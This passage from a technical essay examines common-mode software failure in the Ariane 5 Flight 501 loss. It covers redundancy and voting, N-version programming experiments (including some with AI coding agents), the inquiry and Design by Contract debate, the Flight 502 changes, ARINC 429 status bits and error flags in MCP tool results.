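If failures are independent, as when a memory chip breaks at random, A's failure doesn't change B's chance of failing. That chance is still 1 in 1,000, so both units fail together on one flight in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power surge. The probability of such an event is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The probability that the remaining, independent failures coincide is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. The chance of losing both units is therefore about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before, even though nine in ten of each unit's failures are still independent. The loss of several redundant units from one shared cause is called a common-mode failure.

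| Failures with a shared cause | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| One in ten | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When units share a sizeable cause of failure, a third unit adds almost no protection. An error in software that both units run belongs in the bottom row, because if one unit fails, the other is certain to fail too. In that row, 1 in 1,000 is the chance that a flight triggers the error. Even that figure is far too low for Flight 501, because the rocket's normal trajectory triggered the error.

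The SRIs did differ in one way, because each had its own gyroscopes and accelerometers. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review from the British defence laboratory Dstl, explains that different inputs can protect identical programs if only rare combinations of values trigger the error. But it adds that healthy sensors on one vehicle measure nearly the same thing. BH overflowed 29 seconds into the roughly 40 seconds that alignment ran in flight. If BH grew steadily, the backup's value would have had to be about a quarter lower to stay within the limit until alignment ended, and sensors that inaccurate would have been useless for steering.

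The review describes similar failures in other systems. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped it about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known case of this failure. At NATS, the British air traffic control company, a hidden fault shut down a flight server and then its standby, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights.

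### How many units a vote needs

The inquiry report describes Ariane 5's equipment as having "considerable redundancy". Le Lann replies that two identical units are the weakest redundancy imaginable, and points to the Space Shuttle, which had four redundant computers and a fifth as a spare. Le Lann argues that the number of units a system needs depends on how many may fail and on whether a failed unit stops sending output, and the designers had written down neither assumption.

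If up to f units may fail during a flight, and failed units stop transmitting, f + 1 units are enough because any unit still transmitting is correct. Two SRIs can therefore cover one such failure.

If a failed unit may send wrong values instead of going silent, the receiver has to compare units, and it needs more than 2f of them to tolerate f faulty ones. If one SRI reports a tilt of half a degree and the other reports 97 degrees, the receiver can tell that there is a fault but not which unit has it. If a third SRI also reports half a degree, the majority is right. Tolerating two faulty units takes five, because two wrong units that agree can outvote one good unit and tie with two. Ariane 5 had two SRIs, which was enough to tolerate one that went silent but not one that sent wrong values.

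The rule also requires f to include units that fail together. If the flight triggers an error shared by all n units, f equals n, and n can never exceed 2n. If Flight 501 had carried three identical SRIs and the OBC had taken a majority vote, the two healthy units would have outvoted the first failed unit's diagnostic. Moments later the second unit would have failed too. If it sent the same diagnostic, the two matching diagnostics would have outvoted the last true measurement, and soon all three units would have sent the same wrong output. If the diagnostics differed, the vote would have found no majority. The OBC would then have detected the failure but would still have had no attitude data.

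Le Lann concedes that more inertial reference systems (SRIs) would not have saved the flight. But he also says that comparing SRI values in the on-board computer (OBC) would have made up for the missing range check on horizontal bias (BH). The comparison would have worked only if most of the SRIs had kept working, which was impossible because they ran identical software.

He concludes that engineers who use identical units must either prove that the requirements, design and dimensions contain no errors or make the units different. He compares doing neither to "building on quicksand".

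### Different programs for the same task

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, argues for using different programs because copying software also copies its undiscovered faults. From 1975, his group at the University of California, Los Angeles developed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. All the programs run on the same inputs, and a voting program checks their outputs for a consensus. The specification should state what to compute but not how to compute it. Teams are not allowed to talk to each other, and they send their questions to a coordinator in writing. They may also have to use different languages, algorithms and tools.

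Comparing two versions of a program can only detect a disagreement, which is enough if the system can switch to a safe state. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red if its two programs differ. A rocket 30 seconds into its flight has no such safe state, so it would need at least three versions and a majority vote.

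The expected gain from voting depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson doubted this assumption because people tend to make the same mistakes on the same hard problems, and they tested it in an experiment published in 1986.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 radar points, evaluated fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It produced 241 true-or-false results for each input. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, every program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same common faults from all the programs.

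The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference in the 241 results counted as a failure. Twenty-three programs were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times.

To predict the coincidences under independence, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the measured failure rates. The chance that no program fails on an input is

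P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar calculation gives P₁, the chance that exactly one program fails. The chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of joint failures at about 127 for a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

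They found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

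One suggested explanation for why separately written programs fail together is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. Suppose every program handles the same 99 per cent of inputs correctly and has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on each of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Two such programs fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, even if neither programmer has seen the other's work. That is a hundred times the rate if their failures were independent. Identical copies are the extreme case, because they all fail on exactly the same inputs.

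### What the critics said

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not followed a proper N-version process. They called the programming casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that they had isolated the programmers as UCLA did, some of them 3,000 miles apart, and that the programs failed on average on only 0.07 per cent of inputs.

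The critics also cited a later UCLA study that found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson reply that voting compares the programs' outputs, not their faults, and that different faults had made their programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study did not report the figures needed to test whether programs failed independently.

Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson also count a missing result as a failure. They are clearly right about a rocket, because a vote without a majority gives it no attitude data.

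The best answer to the complaint about method is a NASA-led follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which sixty programmers at four universities wrote twenty versions of an aerospace program. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method closely resembled UCLA's, one of the critics took part, and the team again rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently.

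Voting can still help when failures are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reanalyzed the 1986 data for every possible group of three programs. On average, a majority vote failed 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often.

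Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several diverse versions are a better investment than one excellent one, but Littlewood and colleagues are less sure. In the NASA data, the improvement from using several versions ranged from 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the testers simulated, and it tended to be smaller where the individual programs were more reliable. An engineer therefore cannot tell in advance how much a particular set of versions will help.

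Programs written by AI show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents that used 23 language models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test. Over a million inputs, two or more of them failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many had made the same geometric mistake of using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle enclosing them.

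Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the programs share. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting achieved about 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs failed independently, and only about a quarter when one model had written them all.

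### Whether diversity would have saved Flight 501

A second team might well have protected the BH conversion, since the original team protected four of its seven risky variables. But both teams would have worked from a specification that required alignment to keep running after lift-off and the computer to shut down on any exception, and that left out the Ariane 5 trajectory. Ashmore and colleagues point out that N-version programming cannot correct a wrong requirement.

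They also suggest giving redundant units different functions, for instance by writing one program specifically for degraded operation. On Ariane 5, the backup SRI could simply have stopped its alignment function at lift-off. It would then have had no BH to convert at 37 seconds, and the OBC could have switched to it when the active unit failed.

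## The inquiry, the dispute over the cause and the changes for the next flight

The nine-member Lions board began work on 13 June 1996, nine days after the accident, and ESA and CNES presented its report on 23 July. The board had to find the cause, judge whether the earlier tests had been adequate and recommend corrections. It attributed the rocket's loss of guidance and attitude information to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". It added that the programme's reviews and tests had not examined the SRI, or the flight control system as a whole, well enough to reveal these errors.

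This conclusion covers the overflow and the shutdown, but not what the OBC did with the diagnostic.

### What the board recommended

The board lists the misreading among its twenty findings, directly after the finding that the loss of the mission was inevitable once both SRIs had failed. By that reasoning, the rocket would have been lost even if the OBC had checked the data it received. This is probably why none of the board's fourteen recommendations requires such a check.

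Several recommendations would have stopped the failure at an earlier point. R1 was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run only the software needed in flight. R10 was to include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. R2 was to run complete closed-loop simulations before every mission, with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible. R1 or R2 alone would almost certainly have saved Flight 501.

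Under R6, engineers should, wherever feasible, confine an exception to the task in which it arises and provide a backup capability. On Flight 501, the overflow would then have ended only the alignment task, while the attitude calculation on the same processor continued. Under the broader R3, the project should not allow any sensor to stop sending "best effort data".

Recommendation R5, a review of all flight software, comes closest to addressing the misreading of error output as flight data. Reviewers were to identify the code's assumptions about values supplied by the equipment, check them against the limits on the equipment's use, and verify the range of every internal or communication variable. A thorough reviewer could have also asked what a failed SRI sends, since the flight program treated any data in an attitude field as an attitude.

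But R5 describes work on the ground, so a reviewer could have followed it fully without adding any check to the flight program. A diagnostic could also have fallen within the verified ranges. On the invented scale used earlier, the text "ER" reads as 97.5 degrees, which is within the range the format allows for an angle.

The board also examined the OBC and its flight program for other weaknesses and found none related to the failure. It put the details in the restricted technical report, so outsiders cannot tell how closely it looked at the way the OBC read SRI data.

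The board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until they have shown it to be correct using the best accepted methods, which reversed the programme's earlier view. It therefore called for a backup policy that takes software failures into account.

### A contract for the reused module

The best-known alternative account of the cause is *Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997), published in the January issue of the magazine *Computer*. Jézéquel and Meyer concluded that the project's management, programming language, design, implementation and testing were not at fault. They considered the analysis that left BH unprotected to be right for Ariane 4, and argued that engineers need not check for a condition they have proved cannot occur. They found it "truly unacceptable" that the reused module came without a precise specification. The limit on BH was stated in an obscure part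 of a document and nowhere in the code.

Their remedy was Design by Contract, a method that Meyer had developed together with the programming language Eiffel. Each routine has a precondition, which must hold before another part of the program calls it, and a postcondition, which the routine guarantees when it finishes. In Eiffel, the contract for the BH conversion looks roughly like this, with comments after the double dashes:

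```eiffel
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER is
   require                     -- the caller must ensure this
      horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
   do
      ...                      -- the conversion itself
   end
```

Jézéquel and Meyer thought this would probably have prevented the crash. Their main reason is that a tool can extract the contracts into the documentation, where a quality team would compare each one with how Ariane 5 used the module. Testers can also switch on automatic checks of every contract. The checks could stay on in flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer thought limits on processor time would have ruled this out.

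Checking a contract in flight would not have helped. A violated precondition raises an exception, and the SRI had to shut down on any exception, so both units would still have stopped at about the moment they did. Checks during testing would not have helped either, because nobody tested the SRI on an Ariane 5 trajectory, and such a test would have produced the Operand Error even without a contract. The claim that a contract would have helped therefore depends on its value as documentation.

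Garlington, who had worked on flight controls for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, doubted that the documentation would have been enough. The engineers would have had to record the limit correctly even though they thought an overflow unlikely. The review team would have needed someone who understood the whole launcher and read the source code, though in Garlington's experience senior system engineers often prefer documents in plain English. That reviewer would also have had to give this contract enough attention among many others, and would have needed the Ariane 5 trajectory to work out how large BH could become.

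As an illustration, if each of these five conditions had an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all five would be 0.8^5, or about one in three. The real chance was probably lower, because the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the SRI's specification.

Garlington also criticised the contract itself. In Jézéquel and Meyer's web version of the article, the routine takes a whole number. The overflow occurred while the SRI was converting a floating-point number into a whole one, so checking the whole number would have been too late. The printed version has the right type, but neither version has a lower limit, so −40,000 would pass the check and still not fit into 16 bits.

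Choosing a value for Maximum_bias is also difficult. A programmer might set it to 32,767, the largest value a 16-bit signed integer can hold. If the routine then scaled BH as in Garlington's invented example, at 0.00076 per step, a bias of 30.5 would pass the check but overflow when converted to about 40,000 steps.

The argument continued in newsgroups. Robert Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, thought that almost any extra care with this part of the software would have avoided the crash, and called the claim for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". In the same collection of comments, the software engineer Wes Groleau pointed out that the board had itself wanted a declaration of the SRI's limits, which is close to a contract. He proposed saying that such a declaration "might" have prevented the failure, instead of "probably would have", which seems about right. Robert White, an embedded systems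 engineer, replied to Meyer that the aerospace industry had long worked from written requirements, and that the crash happened because the project had not fully followed this practice.

In August 1997 Meyer wrote that nobody had ever called Design by Contract "sufficient". Garlington (1997), in *Critique of Ariane 5 paper (finally!)*, answered that "probably yes" meant exactly that. Jézéquel conceded, on the web page that carries Dewar's comments, that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary, but thought it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. In this form the proposal is hard to dispute, but it no longer depends on any particular programming language.

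None of this concerns the misreading. Jézéquel and Meyer's account of the flight leaves it out, saying that the exception crashed the software, "hence the onboard computers, hence the mission". But according to the Lions report, the SRI shut down because its specification required it to, and the OBC kept running and steered by what it received.

Engineers could apply the same method to the databus by giving the OBC's steering routine a precondition that its input is a valid measurement. But a program can test this only if it can distinguish valid data from a diagnostic, and the 16 bits of an attitude word did not make that possible.

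### Requirements, language and risk

Peter Ladkin, in a note from the University of Bielefeld (1998), thought that Jézéquel and Meyer had reasoned badly but reached roughly the right conclusion. Ladkin divides a system into requirements, design and hardware. Everyone agreed that the hardware was sound, and Jézéquel and Meyer had argued that the design was too, so they should have concluded that the requirements were at fault. Instead they proposed changing the design by annotating individual modules.

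In Ladkin's account, the program met the Ariane 4 requirements, but nobody carried the limit on BH over into the requirements for Ariane 5. The appropriate remedy would then be a better requirements process, for example one that tests the integrated system as well as checking it against the written requirements. Ladkin's diagnosis is close to what Jézéquel and Meyer called a "reuse specification error", so the disagreement is partly about what to call the error.

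Ladkin still held the programming language, Ada, partly responsible. Garlington had argued that blaming Ada was unfair because the team had deliberately left out a protection that the language offered. Ladkin objected that the same argument would excuse assembly language, since a programmer can write such a protection in it too.

Ladkin thinks a better language would make programmers write an explicit "no handler" wherever they left a possible error unhandled. Safety examiners could then find each mark and ask for the reason, though Ladkin admits they might skim over it. On the SRI, this would have made the decision about BH visible in the source code, where the board found no trace of its justification. The examiners would still have needed the trajectory to see that the justification was wrong.

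Ladkin mentions the OBC only to describe the outcome as "garbage in, garbage out", and does not ask why the OBC could accept the garbage. The note also corrects *The Ariane 5 explosion*, which called inattention to the conversion's precondition the direct cause of the loss. Ladkin writes that accident investigators would normally apply the term "direct cause" to the faulty guidance computations. Those computations were indeed the last computing error before the nozzles moved.

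Other specialists tended to blame their own discipline. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5: Who Dunnit?*, reports that programmers blamed the programming, designers the design, requirements engineers the analysis of changed requirements, test engineers the testing, and project managers the management. A colleague told Nuseibeh that these were all researchers, and that practitioners were much less eager to accept blame.

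Nuseibeh considers all these explanations valid and adds a failure of risk management. On this view, leaving BH unprotected was the correct decision at the time, but nobody reviewed it when the requirements changed. The designers' explanation covers the shutdown of healthy processors as well as the overflow, but none of the explanations covers the flight computer's reading of error output as valid data.

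### Why the OBC could accept a diagnostic

Among these critics, only Le Lann treats the OBC's use of the diagnostic as a fault in its own right.

Le Lann argues that the project failed at system engineering, the work of turning a client's needs into a complete specification for every part before anyone builds it. The range of BH depends on the rocket's velocity, which is a question of physics, so Le Lann does not think programmers should have had to determine it. If a purpose-built chip had done the conversion with the same 16 bits, the flight would have failed in the same way, and Le Lann suggests that the board would then have called it a hardware design error.

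The example of the chip is convincing, but Le Lann overstates the disagreement with the board by claiming that its conclusions and recommendations focus almost exclusively on software engineering. Recommendations R2 and R10 concern the whole system, and R14 called for closer engineering cooperation and clear authority among the partners. ESA also blamed "shortcomings in the system approach concerning the software" for the failure to detect the fault when it presented the report.

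Le Lann's more original point is that the engineers designed the OBC without separating flight data from failure reports or proving that it could tolerate wrong values from an SRI.

Le Lann proposed to close the first gap with the list of messages mentioned earlier and a separate task for failure reports. The meaning of a word on the databus depended on its position, so the engineers would also have had to give these reports their own position or label. When an SRI failed, the failure task would have received its report and the flight program would have received nothing. The SRI would then have behaved, for the flight program, like the "crash-only" unit that the designers had assumed, and the investigators would still have had the diagnostic.

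This separation works only if the failed unit detects its own failure. An SRI with a damaged memory chip might send a wrong angle in the right position, labelled as flight data. Le Lann therefore also wanted a proof that the steering task would receive correct input even when some SRI values were wrong. The engineers would have had to state how many SRIs could be wrong at once and show that the OBC's method of combining their values, such as a majority vote, still gave a correct result. Le Lann notes that computer scientists had long ago solved a harder version, the "Byzantine generals" problem, in which a faulty unit may send different values to different receivers.

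The proof would have failed for Ariane 5, because with only two SRIs, a correct one cannot outvote a wrong one. Attempting it could still have been useful, because the designers would have seen that the OBC had no general defence against a wrong value from the active SRI.

Le Lann was promoting a proof-based method developed at the French research institute INRIA, and expected it to make engineers ask the client for the range of BH on Ariane 5. But the project had already considered whether BH could overflow and had reached the wrong answer. A proof that assumed that answer would have been valid but would not have revealed the overflow. This objection applies less to the list of messages, because engineers can find out what each unit can send from its design, without predicting anything about the flight.

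### The changes for Flight 502

De Dalmau and Gigou report that the project turned the board's recommendations into a plan with more than 40 detailed items. The table lists the main changes with the weaknesses they addressed.

| Weakness on Flight 501 | Recommendation | Change for Flight 502 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment continued after lift-off | R1 | Alignment off in flight, along with every other SRI function that the flight did not use |
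| Any exception shut down the SRI processor | R3, R6 | No processor shutdown in flight; if one happened anyway, the values would freeze at the last valid ones |
| Nobody had checked BH against the trajectory | R5, R10 | Tests of the range of flight conditions that the SRI could handle |
| Software models replaced the SRIs in system tests | R2 | Real SRI electronics in simulations of actual trajectories |
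| The OBC used a diagnostic as flight data | R5, indirectly | A catalogue of everything that could travel over the databus |
| Both SRIs failed | R6, R8 | A review of how the launcher managed double failures |

R8, which has not come up before, was to reconsider which components counted as critical, taking software failures into account.

By mid-December 1996 the engineers had written the SRI changes and tested them at unit level. One of the less obvious changes was that the SRI's mathematical processor would no longer signal an underflow, which occurs when a result is too close to zero for the number format. The SRI would also report any failure in more detail. It could therefore still output diagnostics, and the OBC still had to be able to distinguish them from data.

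The catalogue of databus contents is the part of the plan most like Le Lann's list of events. Until then the project had treated each piece of equipment as a single item and described its software only in the equipment's functional specification. De Dalmau and Gigou concede that the project knew too little about how such software affected other software in the launcher, and the diagnostic was one such effect.

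The project therefore also made Aérospatiale, which was responsible for the launcher's overall design, the "software architect". The company now had to approve the specifications of embedded software, take part in software reviews and verify how using the software would affect the rest of the system.

Engineers can learn from a catalogue that a diagnostic may arrive, but the flight program still needs code to recognise it. De Dalmau and Gigou report that the engineers had analysed how the program managed the two SRIs and had improved its handling of degraded modes, but they do not describe any new test of incoming data.

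The review of double failures was meant to consider whether a mission could continue in a degraded mode after both units of a pair failed. De Dalmau and Gigou describe one result, that an automatic hold would now be possible until seven seconds after H0, just before the solid boosters ignited, instead of only until three seconds before H0. If a unit failed while the Vulcain engine was starting, the rocket could stay on the ground instead of lifting off without a backup. This would not have helped Flight 501, whose SRIs failed in flight.

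The engineers also decided that an anomaly should no longer shut off the backup OBC's processor. For the simulations, they added connections for an actual SRI processor and for gyroscopes on a turntable, which largely reversed the 1992 decision.

### Best-effort data and frozen values

R3 suits the BH overflow, which left the attitude calculation intact, but is harder to apply to other failures. Garlington notes that the board gave no algorithm for the "best estimates" it wanted the SRIs to provide. If an exception arises in the attitude calculation itself, the SRI may have no good value to send. It can repeat the last good value, extrapolate from it or send the doubtful result, but all of these look like measurements when they reach the OBC.

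The Flight 502 modification chose repetition for the case in which the processor stopped despite the other changes. The error from a frozen value is tiny at first but grows quickly. Suppose the frozen reading keeps the nozzles at a small constant angle, which turns the rocket with a constant angular acceleration a. If the rocket was not rotating at the start, and ignoring the effect of the airflow, its attitude changes over t seconds by

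½ × a × t².

If the acceleration is assumed, for illustration, to be 1 degree per second squared, the change is about 0.003 degrees after one 72-millisecond data cycle and half a degree after one second. After 6.3 seconds it is 20 degrees, close to the angle of attack at which Flight 501 broke up. Freezing therefore works well for a few cycles, for example while the OBC switches to the other SRI, but it cannot replace a working sensor for long.

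The more serious objection is that a frozen attitude is plausible. If it arrives without a warning, the fault is silent, meaning it looks like normal operation to the OBC. The consequences depend on whether the other SRI still works.

| What the failed active SRI sends | Other SRI working | Other SRI also failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The OBC can detect the gap and switch | The OBC can detect that it has no data |
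| A diagnostic in place of data | The OBC may order a false correction before it switches | The OBC may order a false correction, as on Flight 501 |
| Frozen values without a warning | The OBC may never switch, and the rocket drifts off course | The rocket drifts off course |
| Frozen values with a warning | The OBC can switch at once | The OBC can use the old values briefly or start an emergency procedure |

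Without a warning, the failure of one SRI could destroy a rocket whose other SRI was working perfectly. A simple shutdown would then be safer.

The published list of changes does not mention a warning, but there probably was one. The original specification already required a failing SRI to indicate its failure on the databus, and on Flight 501 the OBC had some way to detect that SRI 1 was unavailable. The OBC could also have checked for exact repetition. Sensor readings from a moving rocket normally vary a little, so five identical sets in a row, spanning about a third of a second, would be suspicious. Coarse rounding could occasionally produce the same pattern in a healthy unit, so an explicit warning is more reliable.

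R3 also conflicts with Le Lann's preference for units that fall silent when they fail. Silence is safer while another SRI works, but best-effort data are most valuable when none does. The SRI could have met both needs by continuing to send its best estimate, marked as doubtful, so that the OBC used it only when it had nothing better. R3 covers continued sending but does not require the SRI to mark doubtful data.

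### The flight of 30 October 1997

In December 1996 the project aimed to launch on 8 July 1997, but by March it had moved the date to mid-September. ESA's *Ariane 502 launch campaign* (1997) attributes this to additional work to make the launcher more robust and able to operate in degraded modes. In September the project postponed the launch again, to 15 October at the earliest. According to ESA's *Ariane 502, final steps before launch* (1997), an analysis of the launcher's control loop had taken longer than expected, and the flight program needed two more weeks of qualification.

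The rocket finally took off at 10:43 local time on 30 October. ESA announced the same day that the rocket had released two instrument platforms and a small technology satellite 27 minutes into the flight. In November, ESA reported from a preliminary analysis that the software, guidance, attitude control and electrical systems had all worked correctly.

This was good evidence that the modified SRI could handle an Ariane 5 trajectory. It did not test the measures for a failed SRI, because ESA reported no such failure, and without one the OBC had no diagnostic or frozen values to handle. Le Lann had argued in advance that nobody could call the on-board system correct until it had a complete specification, "even if flights 502 and 503 turn out to be successful", and this was a fair warning at least about the handling of failures.

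The flight had other problems. While the main stage was firing, a torque of 900 newton metres made the rocket roll around its long axis, and the Vulcain engine shut down too early. Furniss reports in *As the third Ariane 5 is prepared for launch, there is anxiety* that the payload reached an orbit of 520 by 26,848 kilometres instead of the planned 576 by 35,830. Furniss writes that this would have counted as a partial failure on a commercial mission.

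The engineers suspected either a broken rod on the engine's turbine exhaust lines or roughness inside the nozzle, which could make the gas near the wall spiral. They fired a Vulcain three times on a test stand that measured the torque, and each time it was very similar to the torque in flight. ESA's *Ariane-502* (1998) concludes that the roughness caused the torque and that the torque also caused the early shutdown. The engineers planned to reposition the turbine exhausts to counter the torque and to fly an additional attitude control unit on Flight 503 as a precaution.

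## How a failure is marked: status bits in avionics, flags and text in agent tools

The SRI on Flight 501 reported its own failure, as its specification required, but it put the report where the OBC read flight data. Airliners use a data format with a separate field for reporting failures. The software that connects language models to tools has a rough equivalent, though it is easier to lose in transit.

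### Four ways to mark missing data

A unit that has no valid measurement can stop sending, send a sentinel value, set a status flag or send a separate type of message. All four depend on the receiver to recognize the failure.

| Mark | What the receiver must do | How the mark can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Notice that nothing has arrived within a set time | A slow unit looks like a dead one |
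| Sentinel value | Compare every value with the reserved one | A program that skips the comparison calculates with it |
| Status flag | Read the flag before using the data | The sender sets it wrongly, or a program in between drops it |
| Separate message type | Run a task that handles such messages | Without that task, the failure looks like silence |

Silence works well as a failure signal on a databus with a fixed schedule. Ariane 5's data cycle lasted 72 milliseconds, so the on-board computer could have detected a gap almost at once. A web service may take a tenth of a second or half a minute to answer, so any time limit set for it is a guess, and a timeout doesn't reveal the cause.

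A sentinel value is an ordinary-looking value, such as −9999, that engineers reserve to mean "no data". It needs no extra field, but every program that reads the data has to know the convention. Suppose a file holds the temperatures 21, 22 and −9999, and a program takes their average:

(21 + 22 − 9999) / 3 = −9956 / 3 ≈ −3,319.

Anyone who looks at this result will see that something is wrong, but the error is harder to notice in a larger file. If a thermometer records 21 degrees every hour for a year, except for one hour when it records −9999, the average of the 8,760 values is about 19.9 degrees, which is plausible but more than a degree too low.

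A status flag avoids this because it is separate from the data, so arithmetic on the data cannot erase it. A separate message type, as in Le Lann's proposal for Ariane 5, also keeps the failure report from reaching the program that uses the data.

### The ARINC 429 word

ARINC 429, first released in 1978, is a standard for sending data between the electronic units of commercial aircraft. According to AIM's *ARINC 429 Specification Tutorial* (2019), one transmitter sends to as many as 20 receivers over a pair of wires. The receivers don't acknowledge ordinary data and can't send a query back on the same wires, so it helps if each data word carries its own status.

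A word has 32 bits, usually in five fields.

| Bits | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Label | Identifies the kind of data, and so how to read the rest |
| 9–10 | Source/destination identifier | Distinguishes between sources or receivers |
| 11–29 | Data | Holds the value |
| 30–31 | Sign/status matrix | Gives the status of the data, or in some words its sign |
| 32 | Parity | Makes the number of ones odd |

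For example, an angle might be sent as a binary number under a label whose full scale is 180 degrees. Bit 29 holds the sign. Bit 28 is worth half the scale, or 90 degrees, and each lower data bit is worth half the bit above it. If bit 25 is the only data bit set to 1, the angle is 11.25 degrees. The receiver should use that angle only if the two status bits are 11, the code for normal operation. If they are 00, the code for a failure warning, the receiver should ignore the angle, even if the 19 data bits are the same.

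For binary numbers, the other two codes are "no computed data" (01) and "functional test" (10). "No computed data" means the sender can't produce a reliable value for a reason other than its own failure. A working radio receiver that is out of range of its ground station would be a typical case. "Functional test" marks the data as the result of a test. The Airbus A330 treats such data as valid on the ground and invalid in flight.

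If Ariane 5's databus words had carried a status field like this, and the flight program had checked it, the SRI could have sent its diagnostic in the usual position without the OBC steering by it.

The codes depend on the type of data, however.

| Bits 31 and 30 | Binary number | Decimal digits | Discrete (on/off) data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Failure warning | Plus, north, right | Normal operation |
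| 01 | No computed data | No computed data | No computed data |
| 10 | Functional test | Functional test | Functional test |
| 11 | Normal operation | Minus, south, left | Failure warning |

A receiver that mistook discrete data for a binary number would read a failure warning as normal operation. If a programmer forgets to set the status and the two bits stay at zero, a binary number arrives with a failure warning, which is the safer error, but discrete data arrive marked as normal.

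Words with decimal digits use the status bits for the sign and have no code left for a failure warning. David K, a contributor to an aviation question-and-answer site, explains that the sender can set the digits to 1111 instead. This sentinel value is fairly safe because four bits have sixteen patterns and a decimal digit uses only ten, so 1111 can never be a real digit. A 16-bit integer has no such spare patterns. A program that doesn't check for 1111 could still read it as fifteen and continue.

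### A wrong value with a valid flag

The A330 combines several of these marks, all of which require a unit to detect its own fault. The unit can then flag the affected data as invalid, stop transmitting or shut down, depending on how serious the fault is. It also sends separate messages to the systems that warn the crew and inform maintenance staff.

On 7 October 2008, a unit on a Qantas A330 near Learmonth in Western Australia sent false data without marking it as invalid. It was one of three units that measured the aircraft's motion and the air around it. *In-flight upset*, the report by Australia's transport safety investigators (ATSB), describes how the flight computers used the angle of attack from all three. Normally they averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value deviated strongly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This method was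 very effective, but it could not handle several false spikes from one unit that came 1.2 seconds apart.

Unit 1 began sending bad data while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. According to the ATSB, it flagged most of its inertial data as invalid, and within about five seconds the flight recorder had switched to another unit for those values. But unit 1 still flagged most of its air data as valid, including spikes. The first recorded spike in the angle of attack was 50.6 degrees, when the normal angle in cruise is 2 or 3. The flight computers lower the nose when this angle is too high, to prevent a stall. They did so twice in under three minutes, and the first dive reached −0.8 g, pushing unrestrained people towards the ceiling and injuring many of them.

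So the same unit, on the same flight, showed that a flag works well when the sender sets it but gives little protection against errors the sender doesn't detect. Comparing the three units was the second line of defence, and it also had a gap.

### The path of a failed tool call

Suppose an agent needs the exchange rate for the Swiss franc. The model writes a request to a currency tool, and the harness passes it on, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. In MCP, the harness contains the client, and the program that provides the tool is the server. The server requests the rate from a bank's website, but the website doesn't respond in time, so the server's code raises an exception.

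What happens next depends on how the server is written. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification of 28 July 2026 provides two ways to report errors. A tool execution error is a normal result with a field called isError set to true and text describing the problem. It is meant for failures the model might be able to do something about, such as a failed web request or a date in the wrong format. A protocol error is a separate type of message for unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors.

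The server's programmer could also catch the exception and return its text as an ordinary answer:

```json
{
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Service under maintenance" }],
  "isError": false
}
```

If a programmer leaves out isError, it counts as false, meaning that the call succeeded, according to *CallToolResult*, part of the documentation for one of the Model Context Protocol's programming libraries. In a binary ARINC word, by contrast, status bits left at zero mean failure.

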